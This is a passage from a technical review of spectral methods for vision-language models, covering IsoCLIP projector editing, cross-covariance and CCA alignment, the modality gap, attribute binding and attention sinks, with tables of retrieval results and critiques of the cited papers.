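2. Choose how many pairs to remove from the top, $k_t$, and from the bottom, $k_b$. Call the remaining set $S$.
3. Project each projector onto the directions that remain:

$$\widehat W_i=\Big(\sum_{j\in S}u_j^\top u_j\Big)W_i,\qquad \widehat W_t=\Big(\sum_{j\in S}v_j^\top v_j\Big)W_t$$

4. Compare images using $f\widehat W_i$, and texts using $g\widehat W_t$.

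The singular values of $\Psi$ only determine the order of the directions. They don't appear in the edited projectors, which keep the gains of $W_i$ and $W_t$, so a flat spectrum for $\Psi$ doesn't guarantee that image comparisons weight all directions evenly. For example, if $W_i=\text{diag}(2,1)$ and $W_t=\text{diag}(0.5,1)$, then $\Psi$ is the identity matrix. Its spectrum is flat, so IsoCLIP would have no uneven ends to remove. But $W_i$ maps the perpendicular image vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

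Magistri and colleagues show that, in the real models, a few directions of $W_i$ dominate the original similarities between images, and that removing the ends of the spectrum spreads the weight over more directions. On CUB with ViT-L/14, the typical similarity between images of different bird species fell from about 0.6 to 0.4, while that between images of the same species fell only from about 0.9 to 0.8.

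### Retrieval results

The main test covers 13 image datasets, including cars, pets, textures, satellite images and landmarks. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which is 100 if the correct matches come first in the ranking for every query. Magistri and colleagues compare IsoCLIP with three alternatives:

- Unprojected features: compare the vectors $f$ directly and skip the projector.
- Whitening: replace all the singular values of $W_i$ with 1, which evens out its gains but keeps all its directions.
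- Text inversion: the method of Mistretta and colleagues, which takes 150 optimisation steps to find an artificial word whose text embedding matches the query image.

| Model | Original | Unprojected | Whitened | Text inversion | IsoCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 40.9 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.0 | 45.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 46.3 | 48.4 | 49.0 | 49.4 | 52.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | 54.3 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 60.7 |
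| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 49.4 | 49.8 | 49.7 | 51.6 | 51.2 |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp | 56.3 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 58.7 | 58.6 |

IsoCLIP clearly performs best on OpenAI's models. It is also much faster than text inversion, taking 6 milliseconds per query on ViT-B/16 compared with about 1.9 seconds. Whitening provides 2.7 points of the 6.5-point improvement on that model, so evening out the gains across directions helps, but the choice of directions seems to matter more.

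The DataComp models benefit less, and text inversion matches or slightly outperforms IsoCLIP on them. Skipping or whitening the projector also gains at most 0.6 points. This suggests that these models' projectors distort image comparisons less.

Text-to-text retrieval uses one caption of an image to find the other captions of the same image. IsoCLIP raised ViT-B/16's average score across three caption datasets from 37.3 to 41.2. The corresponding inversion method, which turns the query text into an artificial image, scored 39.9 and took about 12 seconds per query. On the DataComp version of ViT-B/16, IsoCLIP and inversion tied at 45.3.

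IsoCLIP also improved nearest-class-average classification, which assigns each test image to the class whose average training-image vector is most similar to its own. Accuracy over ten datasets rose from 77.4% to 80.1% for ViT-B/16.

### Do the cut-offs follow the spectrum?

For each model, Magistri and colleagues chose the $k_t$ and $k_b$ that worked best on a single dataset, Caltech101 (photographs of common objects) for images and COCO for text. The table gives the results for four models.

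| Model | Directions | Removed for images (top, bottom) | Kept | Removed for text (top, bottom) | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 512 | 150, 50 | 312 | 20, 100 | 392 |
| ViT-B/16 | 512 | 200, 50 | 262 | 10, 50 | 452 |
| ViT-L/14 | 768 | 250, 200 | 318 | 10, 300 | 458 |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp | 512 | 100, 100 | 312 | 2, 150 | 360 |

Tuning on Caltech101 doesn't explain the improvement on images. Without that dataset, the average gain for ViT-B/16 is 6.7 points instead of 6.5.

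The cut-offs are a bigger problem for the idea that the flat band is what matters. The spectrum of ViT-B/16 bends near 50, but the image version removes 200 directions from the top, so about 150 of them come from the flat part. The text version removes only ten and keeps about 40 from the steep part. A flat spectrum is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a direction to be useful. (A cut inside the flat part is also poorly determined, because near-equal singular values leave the order of the directions partly arbitrary.)

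The cut-offs support the asymmetry between images and text. In all four models, the image version removes far more from the top than the text version does. It removes less from the bottom in three of the models and the same amount in the fourth. So the order of the singular values carries information about which directions help which task, even though the shape of the curve doesn't show where to cut.

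### Are the ends specific to one modality?

"Text-specific" is an odd description for a singular pair, since every pair has an image direction and a text direction. It may mean that captions differ along $v_j$ while all images have nearly the same component along $u_j$. For a given caption, the pair would then add nearly the same amount to every image's score. As with attention scores, a shared amount doesn't affect the ranking, so removing the pair would barely change which images the caption retrieves, apart from small effects of the normalisation.

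Magistri and colleagues report that text-to-image retrieval gets worse when they use the edited projectors. At least some of the removed pairs must therefore help link particular captions with particular images. How much they contribute is unknown, because the paper and its supplement don't report the size of the loss or any separate tests of the two ends. A small loss would be mostly consistent with the three-band reading, but a large one would mean that much of the link depends on the supposedly specific ends.

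The loss is easy to avoid in practice. Magistri and colleagues suggest storing the unprojected image vectors, then applying the original projectors for text queries and the edited one for image queries. This adds one matrix multiplication.

The bottom of the spectrum may contain noise rather than anything specific to images. In *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026) averaged the covariance matrices of image and caption embeddings to find directions of the shared space along which both vary little. In ViT-L/14, removing 164 of these low-variance directions, out of 768 axes in total, lowered top-five accuracy on ImageNet only from 91.2% to 91.1%, whereas removing 164 of the same 768 axes at random lowered it to 89.3%. The images with the largest components along the low-variance directions were mostly placeholders for missing pictures.

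Grzywaczewski and colleagues rank directions by variance in the data, while IsoCLIP ranks them by gain in the weights, so the noise directions aren't the same as the bottom of $\Psi$. The counts also differ in SigLIP2 B/16, where the best image version of IsoCLIP removes only 50 directions from the bottom, compared with Grzywaczewski and colleagues' 185 noise directions. But if the two sets overlap substantially, most of the damage to text-to-image retrieval probably comes from removing the top directions.

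### Models with a nonlinear projector

SigLIP2 is a later model of the same general kind as CLIP. Its text projector is linear, but its image vectors pass through a small network with a nonlinearity, so there is no fixed $W_i$ to multiply by $W_t^\top$. In row-vector form, this network computes

$$x\;\to\;x+\phi\big(\text{LN}(x)W_1+b_1\big)W_2+b_2$$

where LN is layer normalisation and $\phi$ is GELU, a smooth function that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. Magistri and colleagues replace the network with a linear approximation. They fold the gains and offsets of the layer normalisation into $W_1$ and $b_1$, giving $\widetilde W_1$ and $\tilde b_1$, and treat the rest of the normalisation as if it did nothing. They also replace $\phi(z)$ with $z/2$. The result is

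$$x\;\to\;x\big(I+\tfrac12\widetilde W_1W_2\big)+\tfrac12\tilde b_1W_2+b_2$$

They append the constant part to the matrix as an extra row and use the result as $W_i$.

This approximation requires no data, unlike a Jacobian computed at a particular image, but it is crude because GELU has a slope of ½ only at zero. GELU is 1.95 at $z=2$ and −0.05 at $z=-2$, where the approximation gives 1 and −1.

IsoCLIP nevertheless raised SigLIP2's average on the 13 image datasets from 59.0 to 61.7, though scores fell on flowers (89.3 to 87.2) and aircraft (41.8 to 40.9). It is hard to tell how much of the overall gain comes from removing the ends of the spectrum, because Magistri and colleagues don't report a version with the linear approximation alone, and on CLIP, skipping the projector was enough to improve retrieval.

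### Is there a misalignment to repair?

In *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, Herzog and Wang (2026) argue that the evidence for misalignment has a simpler explanation. Part of their argument is that, in a shared space of $d$ dimensions, an image's similarities to $d$ linearly independent captions determine its vector. If training fixes the similarities between images and captions, it therefore also fixes the similarities between images, so these cannot vary independently and become misaligned.

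This holds for exact similarities, but training only gets them approximately right. Suppose the shared space has two dimensions and the captions are (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1), which are almost parallel. An error of 0.01 in an image's similarity to the second caption then changes the image's second coordinate by 0.1. Real captions also vary much less along some directions than others. Along the directions where they vary least, image vectors could be loosely constrained and poorly calibrated, though not completely free.

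The experiments are more persuasive. On a simple dataset of cats and dogs, ViT-B/16 scored 99.3 mAP with text queries and 87.1 with image queries. Earlier work took this gap as a sign of misalignment, but DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images alone, scored 81.8 and 84.3 with image queries, so a lack of image-to-image training can't be the reason. Herzog and Wang attribute the gap to the ambiguity of the task. The word "dog" specifies what should match, but a photograph of a dog on a sofa could reasonably match a cat on a similar sofa.

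Magistri and colleagues used the same dataset to illustrate their method, IsoCLIP, which reduced the overlap between dog–dog and dog–cat similarities from 0.464 to 0.293, where 1 means identical distributions. Herzog and Wang found almost the same overlap in SigLIP and SigLIP2, even though only SigLIP2's training includes an image-to-image objective. Overlap is therefore not good evidence of misalignment, but IsoCLIP did help with the task, since it also retrieved more dogs correctly.

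If ambiguity is the problem, keeping only the directions that distinguish kinds of object should help too. Herzog and Wang computed the principal components of the text embeddings of the ImageNet class names and projected the image embeddings onto the first half of them. The table compares this method with IsoCLIP on the 12 datasets that both papers used. Each method has its own baseline because the two papers' original scores differ slightly.

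| Model | Original → IsoCLIP | Original → class-name projection |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 42.4 → 46.6 | 43.3 → 50.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 55.3 → 61.5 | 55.4 → 62.9 |
| SigLIP2 B/16 | 60.8 → 63.4 | 60.4 → 65.9 |

The class-name projection improves all three models more than IsoCLIP does. It also helps SigLIP2 about as much as SigLIP, and IsoCLIP improves SigLIP2 too. Both results are hard to explain if the projections repair damage caused by purely cross-modal training. However, the class names give the method outside information about which distinctions matter. IsoCLIP finds its directions in the weights and needs a labelled dataset only to set two cut-offs, so it is impressive that it gets most of the same improvement on ViT-L/14.

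If the ambiguity explanation is right, such projections should help less, or even do harm, when the labels don't describe the main object. Herzog and Wang confirmed this on driving photographs, where their projection lowered mAP by 2.3 points for weather and 1.0 for time of day. IsoCLIP's results show a similar pattern. On ViT-L/14, it raised the score for pets from 47.3 to 63.5, but the score for scenes (the SUN397 dataset) only from 39.1 to 41.0, which is below the 42.0 for unprojected features. In the classification test, it lowered accuracy on scenes from 76.7% to 75.8%.

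*Project and Mix* (2026) gives a more extreme case. For pictures of Lego bricks, which CLIP matches poorly with text, the image directions outside the space spanned by the class names separated the classes better than those inside it. Any method that selects image directions by their link to text, including IsoCLIP, could discard the most useful directions on data like this.

### The spectrum also depends on the inputs

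The three bands come from the weights alone. Zhao and Li define an interaction spectrum that also takes the inputs into account. It consists of the singular values of the similarity function itself, weighted by how often each input occurs. For the numerator of CLIP's similarity, these are the singular values of

$$C_f^{1/2}\,\Psi\,C_g^{1/2},\qquad C_f=\mathbb{E}[f^\top f],\quad C_g=\mathbb{E}[g^\top g]$$

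This applies activation weighting to both sides of the matrix. The values equal those of $\Psi$ if both inputs are "white", meaning equally large in every direction and uncorrelated between directions. There is no reason to expect the vectors that enter CLIP's projectors to be white.

The boundary between encoder and projector is also partly arbitrary. CLIP applies a layer normalisation with learned gains just before each projector, and IsoCLIP does not fold these gains into the projectors it analyses. As with attention heads, folding would change the spectrum but not the model's output. For example, if $\Psi$ is the 2 × 2 identity matrix and the image encoder's final gains are 10 and 1, folding gives diag(10, 1), which turns a flat spectrum into a steep one. Repeating the band test with folded projectors would show whether the three bands reflect how CLIP links images and text or depend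 partly on where its designers placed the last gains.

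## Estimating the alignment matrix from paired images and captions

The inter-modal operator exists only when a fixed matrix maps each encoder's output into a shared space. Separately trained encoders have no such matrices, and a nonlinear projector has no single matrix that holds for every input. In both cases, researchers have to estimate an alignment matrix from data, usually from the cross-covariance of paired image and caption embeddings. The cross-covariance is also useful for CLIP, because the projectors alone don't show which directions the embeddings of real images and captions occupy.

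### The cross-covariance and its SVD

Let the rows of $X$ be the embeddings of $n$ images and the rows of $Y$ those of their captions, and subtract the average row from each matrix. The cross-covariance and its SVD are

$$C_{XY}=\frac{1}{n}X^\top Y=\sum_j\sigma_j\,u_j^\top v_j$$

Of all pairs of unit vectors, $u_1$ and $v_1$ give the projections with the largest covariance. Each later pair does the same among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. The singular value is the covariance itself, which Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *COMET*, split into three factors:

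$$\sigma_j=\text{correlation}_j\times\text{spread of images along }u_j\times\text{spread of captions along }v_j$$

(Spread means standard deviation.) A large singular value can therefore mean a reliable link, or just a lot of variation on both sides.

Orthogonal Procrustes looks for the rotation or reflection $R$ that brings $XR$ closest to $Y$. Expanding the squared error gives

$$\lVert XR-Y\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2n\,\text{trace}(R^\top C_{XY})$$

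Only the last term depends on $R$, and $R=\sum_j u_j^\top v_j$ maximizes it. This $R$ is the SVD of the cross-covariance with every singular value set to 1. Murphy and Brostow used the same step to map word directions between models.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) removes the spreads instead. It whitens both sets of embeddings, so that each has variance 1 in every direction, before taking the SVD. Gordon, Levi and Gilboa (2026), in *SCoCCA*, apply it to CLIP embeddings. With $C_X$ and $C_Y$ for the covariances of the images and the captions, the matrix to decompose is

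$$C_X^{-1/2}\,C_{XY}\,C_Y^{-1/2}$$

Its singular values are correlations, so they lie between 0 and 1.

Four invented pairs are enough to show the difference:

| Image | Caption |
|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| (3, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| (−3, 1) | (1, −2) |
| (−3, −1) | (−1, 0) |

All the averages are already zero, and the cross-covariance is

$$C_{XY}=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 3 and 1. The larger one links the image's first coordinate to the caption's second, and the smaller one links the image's second coordinate to the caption's first. Procrustes swaps the two coordinates, which takes the first image to (1, 3), near its caption at (1, 2). CCA reverses the order, with correlations of 0.71 and 1, because the image's second coordinate varies little but predicts the caption's first coordinate perfectly.

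CCA's results also do not change under any invertible linear transformation of either set of embeddings, whereas the singular values of the cross-covariance are unchanged only by rotations and reflections. This helps when comparing models. According to *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026), a linear map relates the embeddings of two contrastive models if their similarities agree on suitable anchor examples. In a synthetic test by Zhao and Li, whitening raised the agreement between the directions of two independently trained encoders from 0.684 to 1.000.

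The drawback of canonical correlation analysis is that it needs more data. With 500 pairs and 384 dimensions on each side, at least 269 of the canonical correlations equal exactly 1 even if the embeddings are random. After centering, the image and caption projections each span 384 dimensions of the same 499-dimensional space, so they must share at least 269 dimensions.

### Contrastive training as an SVD

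Nakada, Gulluk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data*, show that contrastive training is itself closely related to an SVD when the encoders are linear. Let $x_i$ and $y_j$ be the inputs, $G_1$ and $G_2$ the encoders' matrices, and $x_iG_1G_2^\top y_j^\top$ the similarity. Every similarity is linear in the product $G_1G_2^\top$, so the gradient of the loss with respect to that product is a weighted sum of the matrices $x_i^\top y_j$. With the sign reversed, it is the contrastive cross-covariance:

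$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i\,x_i^\top y_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ne j}b_{ij}\,x_i^\top y_j$$

For CLIP's loss, up to a constant factor, $b_{ij}$ is the average of the softmax probabilities of caption $j$ given image $i$ and of image $i$ given caption $j$. The weight $a_i$ is one minus the same average for the true pair. The weights are therefore small for true pairs that the model already matches correctly and large for false pairs to which it assigns high probability.

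Gradient descent changes the encoders to increase the overlap between $G_1G_2^\top$ and $S$. If $S$ stayed fixed and the loss included a penalty of $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\lVert G_1G_2^\top\rVert_F^2$, the best encoders with $r$ output dimensions would satisfy

$$G_1G_2^\top=\frac{1}{\rho}\sum_{k=1}^{r}\sigma_k\,u_k^\top v_k$$

where the singular values and vectors are those of $S$. This follows from the Eckart–Young theorem. For a simplified linear loss, $S$ does stay fixed and equals the ordinary cross-covariance, so the optimum is exactly its truncated SVD. With CLIP's loss, the weights change at every step, so each step moves towards the SVD of a different matrix.

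The theory also suggests why paired data are useful. Nakada and colleagues analyse a model in which each image and caption consists of a shared signal plus independent noise. The noise can dominate the covariance of the images alone, but it averages out of the cross-covariance. They prove that training with the linear loss recovers the shared directions even when some pairs are mismatched, provided a non-negligible fraction are correct.

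CLIP violates most of the assumptions because its encoders are deep networks, its similarities are cosines rather than plain inner products, and its loss has no such penalty. *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (2025) describes linear maps and shared-factor models as far from how CLIP is used in practice, and extends the analysis to general data distributions and classes of encoder. The gradient formula has a counterpart for smooth nonlinear encoders, but the truncated SVD solution requires linear encoders. The closest realistic case is training only CLIP's projectors on frozen encoders, where $G_1G_2^\top$ is the inter-modal operator.

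Gordon and colleagues split CLIP's contrastive loss into a part that rewards high similarity between matching images and captions and a part that penalises high similarities overall. On whitened embeddings, the first part is proportional to CCA's objective, so they conclude that CCA implicitly optimises CLIP's loss. However, CCA's objective leaves out the second part, so a better CCA score doesn't necessarily mean a lower loss.

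### Matching spectra and matching directions

If two encoders never saw paired data, their embeddings may still have a similar structure. Sarkar (2026), in *On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations*, looked for this in DINOv2 and MiniLM, a text encoder, using 1,000 Flickr30k photographs and the average embedding of each photograph's five captions. The method comes from computational geometry, where it matches points on 3D shapes:

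1. For each encoder, connect every item to its 15 nearest neighbours. Put the connection weights, which are larger for closer items, in a matrix $W$.
2. Compute the graph Laplacian $L=I-D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of $W$.
3. Take the 50 eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues. Each gives every item a number that changes slowly between neighbours, so together they describe broad groupings.
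4. Use some known image–caption pairs, called anchors, to fit a 50 × 50 matrix that converts image coordinates in this basis into text coordinates. This matrix is the functional map.

If the two graphs were identical, with distinct eigenvalues, the eigenvalues would match and the functional map would be diagonal. The eigenvalues nearly matched, ranging from 0.032 to 0.662 for images and from 0.030 to 0.655 for text. After both lists were scaled to end at 1, their root-mean-square difference was 0.043. But on average, less than 5% of the squared weight in each row of the map lay on the diagonal. The map's orthogonality error, which is zero for a pure rotation, was 70.15. Sarkar concludes that the encoders capture a similar amount of structure but organise it along different directions.

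The evidence for both halves is weaker than it looks. The eigenvalues don't depend on the pairing, so assigning every photograph a random caption would give the same 0.043. Sarkar also notes that the similarity may partly come from building both graphs the same way. As for the directions, each set of eigenvectors is orthonormal, so if the fit used all 1,000 pairs, the map would be the product of the two sets and its orthogonality error could not exceed 0.14. The 70.15 must therefore come mostly from fitting 2,500 entries with 50 anchors. The eigenvalues are also only about 0.013 apart on average, so individual eigenvectors may be arbitrary mixtures. Comparing the two 50-dimensional subspaces using every pair would be a fairer test.

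The study also used the functional map for retrieval. The table gives the percentage of photographs for which the top result was a correct caption. Relative representations describe each item by its similarities to the anchors, so they need no fitted map.

| Method | 20 anchors | 100 anchors | 500 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional map | 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Procrustes | 2.1 | 12.1 | 55.5 |
| Relative representations | 3.4 | 13.4 | 26.6 |
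| CCA | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

CLIP scored 79.5% on individual captions, and Procrustes seems to come surprisingly close with 500 anchors. However, Sarkar scores retrieval over all 1,000 pairs, including the anchors, and describes no separate test set. Procrustes's three scores are very close to the anchors' shares of those pairs (2%, 10% and 50%), so it may be retrieving little beyond the pairs used to fit it. The functional map does badly either way.

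### How much of the modality gap is a shift of the mean?

CLIP was trained on image–caption pairs, but its image and caption embeddings still occupy separate regions. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) summarises several competing explanations of this modality gap, including the separate narrow cones that random initialisation produces and a local minimum of the contrastive loss at low temperatures. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) instead attributes the gap to an information imbalance, since an image contains much more than its caption describes.

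In spectral terms, the simplest part of the gap is the difference between the means. If $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ are the average embeddings, skipping centring adds the rank-one matrix $\mu_X^\top\mu_Y$ to the cross-covariance. The linear loss from the previous theory can't explain this difference, because adding the same vector to every image embedding leaves that loss unchanged.

In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the gap the means explain. They trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings of six models, with a small penalty that encourages an image and its caption to activate the same features. Most features responded to both images and text, but a few very strong ones responded to only one modality and acted almost like constant offsets.

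The table compares ways of closing the gap in CLIP. The neighbour score measures how well an embedding's distance to its tenth-nearest image embedding separates captions from images.

| Change to the embeddings | Distance between means | Accuracy of a linear classifier | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtract each modality's mean | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Remove the direction between the means | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
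| Remove the coordinates that differ most | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Remove single-modality features | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Subtracting the means is enough to defeat a linear classifier, but captions remain easy to tell apart by their distances to images. The mean is therefore only part of the gap. The fourth row tests a finding from *Two Effects, One Trigger* that a few coordinates account for most of the difference between the means. (That difference is always a single direction, so the number of coordinates it occupies depends on the basis.)

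Dhimoïla and colleagues' own figures show that removing the single-modality features harms performance somewhat, although they say it doesn't. On COCO, the share of queries with the right top result fell by 5.2 percentage points on average, and from 53.4% to 43.0% for the smallest CLIP model. Subtracting the means raised the average by 0.4 points. A common method that also adds the midpoint of the two means back to every embedding lowered it by 11.1 points. Adding a random vector instead of the midpoint lowered it by 9.9 points, so most of the damage seems to come from adding a shared vector rather than from closing the gap.

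### The tail of the spectrum in audio–text models

Zhu and colleagues found a second part of the gap in CLAP, a counterpart of CLIP for audio and text. They took the SVD of the cross-covariance of 19,195 pairs from Clotho, a set of captioned recordings. The singular values dropped to nearly zero within about the first 100 of the 1,024 directions. After that, the audio and text directions paired by the SVD also stopped pointing the same way.

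The remaining 924 directions account for about 17% of the squared length of the centred text embeddings and 13% for audio, but they contribute almost nothing to the score. For true pairs, matched directions contributed 0.1937 to the similarity on average, and 0.1931 of that came from the first 100.

Keeping only those 100 directions barely affected retrieval on Clotho's test set, where text queries ranked the right recording first 17.3% of the time, compared with 17.4% originally. The directions transferred less well to another dataset, AudioCaps, where the top-result score for audio queries fell from 40.7% to 35.0%. Separate PCAs of audio and text, also cut to 100 directions, scored 0.06% on Clotho's text queries. PCA may still have kept the shared information, but an audio axis has no reason to correspond to the text axis of the same rank, so comparing the two coordinate by coordinate is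 meaningless.

CLIP may not have the same cut-off. The spectrum of its projector product has a wide, nearly flat band, although that spectrum comes from weights rather than paired data.

### Shrinking the gap directions instead of removing them

*TowerBridge* (Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) measures how the gap directions affect retrieval in 24 CLIP models. It averages the outer products $e_i^\top e_t$ of image and caption embeddings (row vectors) over matched pairs, then subtracts the average over hard negatives, the wrong matches with the highest similarity. The result, $D$, is a simple version of the contrastive cross-covariance that gives equal weight to hard negatives in each search direction and no weight to other false pairs. Because image and caption embeddings share a space, the paper can take the eigenvectors of the symmetric part of $D$, $(D+D^\top)/2$. A negative eigenvalue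 marks a direction that adds more, on average, to the similarity of hard negatives than to that of matched pairs.

The two most negative directions lay roughly along the common mean and the gap, with cosine similarities of 0.74 and 0.61. The table shows how editing them changed retrieval on COCO. The score is the sum of six recall percentages, so its maximum is 600.

| Edit | Average change |
|---|---|
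| Subtract each modality's mean | −20.2 |
| Remove the two directions | −48.6 |
| Shrink the two directions by 10% | +7.8 |
| Shrink the most negative quarter of directions by 10% | +12.5 |
| Remove that quarter | −124.1 |

The losses are puzzling because the two directions carry almost no information about which caption belongs to which image, adding 0.100 to the similarity of a matched pair and 0.099 to that of a random pair. But across random pairs, their contribution has a correlation of −0.63 with that of all the other directions, so it cancels some of the variation in the others' contribution. Removing the two directions worsened the problem of hubs, which are items that come up for many queries they don't match, while shrinking the directions slightly made hubs less common. Alomari and colleagues point out that these correlations don't establish the cause.

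The loss from subtracting the means conflicts with the small gain that Dhimoïla and colleagues report. One difference is that they computed their figures from autoencoder reconstructions, not the original embeddings.

The choice of negatives, and therefore the weights in the contrastive cross-covariance, greatly affects the results. With random negatives, $D$ becomes an estimate of the ordinary cross-covariance, and one round of shrinking gained 3.4 points across 16 models, 7.7 fewer than with hard negatives.

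The full recipe adds a second, weaker round of shrinking with new hard negatives. It developed out of edits that the AI agent GPT-6 Astra made to 13 CLIP models. The recipe gained 16.8 points on COCO's test set across 21 models, while the median size of the modality gap changed by only 0.1% in the 18 models where it was measured, so better retrieval evidently doesn't require a smaller gap. Clustering may be different, because a clustering algorithm compares all the images and captions together, and an offset between the two can split them by modality. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) reports that closing the gap during training improves clustering by meaning.

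### Information that is present but misaligned

CLIP often fails to distinguish "an orange square and a blue triangle" from "a blue square and an orange triangle". Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, asked whether the embeddings lack information about which attribute belongs to which object or whether the similarity score fails to use it. On three sets of synthetic two-object scenes, CLIP's ViT-L/14 picked the right caption over the swapped one 50–58% of the time, where chance is 50%. Yet linear classifiers predicted a given object's colour or texture from the image embedding with 95–99% accuracy, and from the text embedding with at least 99%.

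High classifier accuracy alone doesn't prove that embeddings encode which colour belongs to which object. Even when encoders were deliberately trained to ignore this information, classifiers reached 66% accuracy for images and 85% for text, far above the 12% expected by chance. But accuracy was clearly higher with CLIP's embeddings.

They then froze CLIP and trained one square matrix $A$, which multiplies the text embeddings before the comparison. The training included captions with swapped attributes as false matches. Accuracy on the three datasets rose to 94–97%, and the cosine similarities between the classifier weights for images and for text rose from 0.09–0.20 to 0.65–0.78. CLIP already had image and text directions for "red cube", but its similarity score hardly connected them. This fits the way CLIP learns, because ordinary captions rarely require it to distinguish which attribute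 belongs to which object. CCA would also suit this case, because it can rank a reliable link highly even if the link accounts for little variance.

On real photographs, the gains were smaller. With ViT-B/32 and a matrix trained on COCO, accuracy on the ARO benchmark rose from 63% to 69% for attributes and from 63% to 82% for relations. Fine-tuning the whole model with similar false captions gave 71% for attributes and 81% for relations. But the matrix lowered ImageNet accuracy from 56% to 46%.

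Some of the benchmark gains depend on the false captions used in training. Without them, accuracy on relations was 59%, below the original CLIP, but results on synthetic scenes hardly changed. The matrix also failed on pairings withheld from training, such as brown cubes, scoring 1.29%, while a fully fine-tuned CLIP scored 0.25%. A linear map can thus recover which attribute belongs to which object for familiar combinations, but these experiments provide no evidence that it learns a general rule.

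## Reading the spectra of attention maps and hidden states

To see how a generative VLM handles one photograph and one question, an analyst can record and decompose the attention maps and hidden states it computes for that input. The cross-covariance can't show this because it averages over many image–caption pairs.

### The text-to-image block

In a generative VLM, most entries of an attention map describe image tokens attending to other image tokens. To see how a question draws on the image, keep only the rows for the question's tokens and the columns for the image tokens they attend to. With $\mathcal T$ for the positions of the question's tokens and $\mathcal V$ for those of the image tokens, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Spectrum Regularization for Replay-Free Continual Multimodal LLMs*, write this block as

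$$B=P[\mathcal T,\mathcal V]$$

Here $P$ is the attention map. The block is non-zero only if the image comes before the question, because tokens can't attend to later ones. Arranging one row of $B$ in the image's grid of patches gives a heat map for one word.

Take a question of three words and an image of four patches, and compare two possible blocks:

$$B_{\text{concentrated}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.1&0.1&0.1\\0.7&0.1&0.1&0.1\\0.7&0.1&0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B_{\text{spread}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.1&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.7&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.7&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

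The concentrated block has singular values of 1.25, 0 and 0, and an effective rank of 1. The spread block has singular values of 0.92, 0.60 and 0.60, and an effective rank of 2.94. One dominant singular value therefore means that all the words attend to the same patches in the same proportions.

A single non-zero singular value doesn't mean that the tokens attend to only a few patches. A block in which every entry is 0.25 also has only one, although its attention is perfectly even. The right singular vector distinguishes concentrated attention from even attention because it contains the pattern that the rows share.

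Attention weights are never negative, so the leading singular pair mostly captures what the words have in common, even in the spread block. Subtracting the average row removes this shared part, which reduces the concentrated block to zero and leaves the spread block with two singular values of 0.60.

In a real model, the rows add up to less than one because words also attend to other words. A word with 80% of its attention on the image counts 16 times as much in the squared total as a word with 20% in the same pattern. To study only where words attend in the image, an analyst should first divide each row by its sum.

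### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of the attention regardless of its relevance. Researchers first described sinks in language models and later found image patches that behave the same way. *SAGE* (Song and Yoo, 2026) shows that these visual sinks depend on the layer. In one photograph, attention in the middle layers moved to a menu board when the question was about the price of an espresso, and to a clock when it was about the time. In the early and late layers, attention stayed on nearly the same patches whichever question was asked.

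They measure this in two ways. One is the overlap between the 5% of patches that get the most attention under different prompts for the same image. The other is spectral. For each head, they stack the attention scores from many prompts and generated tokens into a matrix with a column for each image token, and compute the share of its squared size that belongs to the first singular pair:

$$\rho_1=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

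For the blocks above, this share would be 100% and 54%. If attention always falls on the same sinks, the rows look alike and $\rho_1$ is high. Across the layers of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, on two datasets, the two measures correlated at 0.89 to 0.94.

However, Song and Yoo use the scores from before the softmax and don't mention centring them, so $\rho_1$ can be high for reasons unrelated to sinks. Suppose three prompts give four patches the scores (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 0). The three singular values are equal, so $\rho_1$ is 33%. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change how attention is divided among the patches, but it raises $\rho_1$ to 99.4%. Such offsets are likely, since image keys tend to share a large component.

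SAGE is also the name of the paper's method for redirecting attention, which changes attention scores rather than removing a singular direction. In one or more decoder layers, it adds 5 to the scores of patches inside a marked region of the image and subtracts 2 from the others. This multiplies the odds of attending to a marked patch over an unmarked one by $e^7$, or about 1,100. A separate vision model chooses the region. CLIP picks the patches most similar to the question, while DINOv3 and a standard vision transformer pick prominent patches without using the question.

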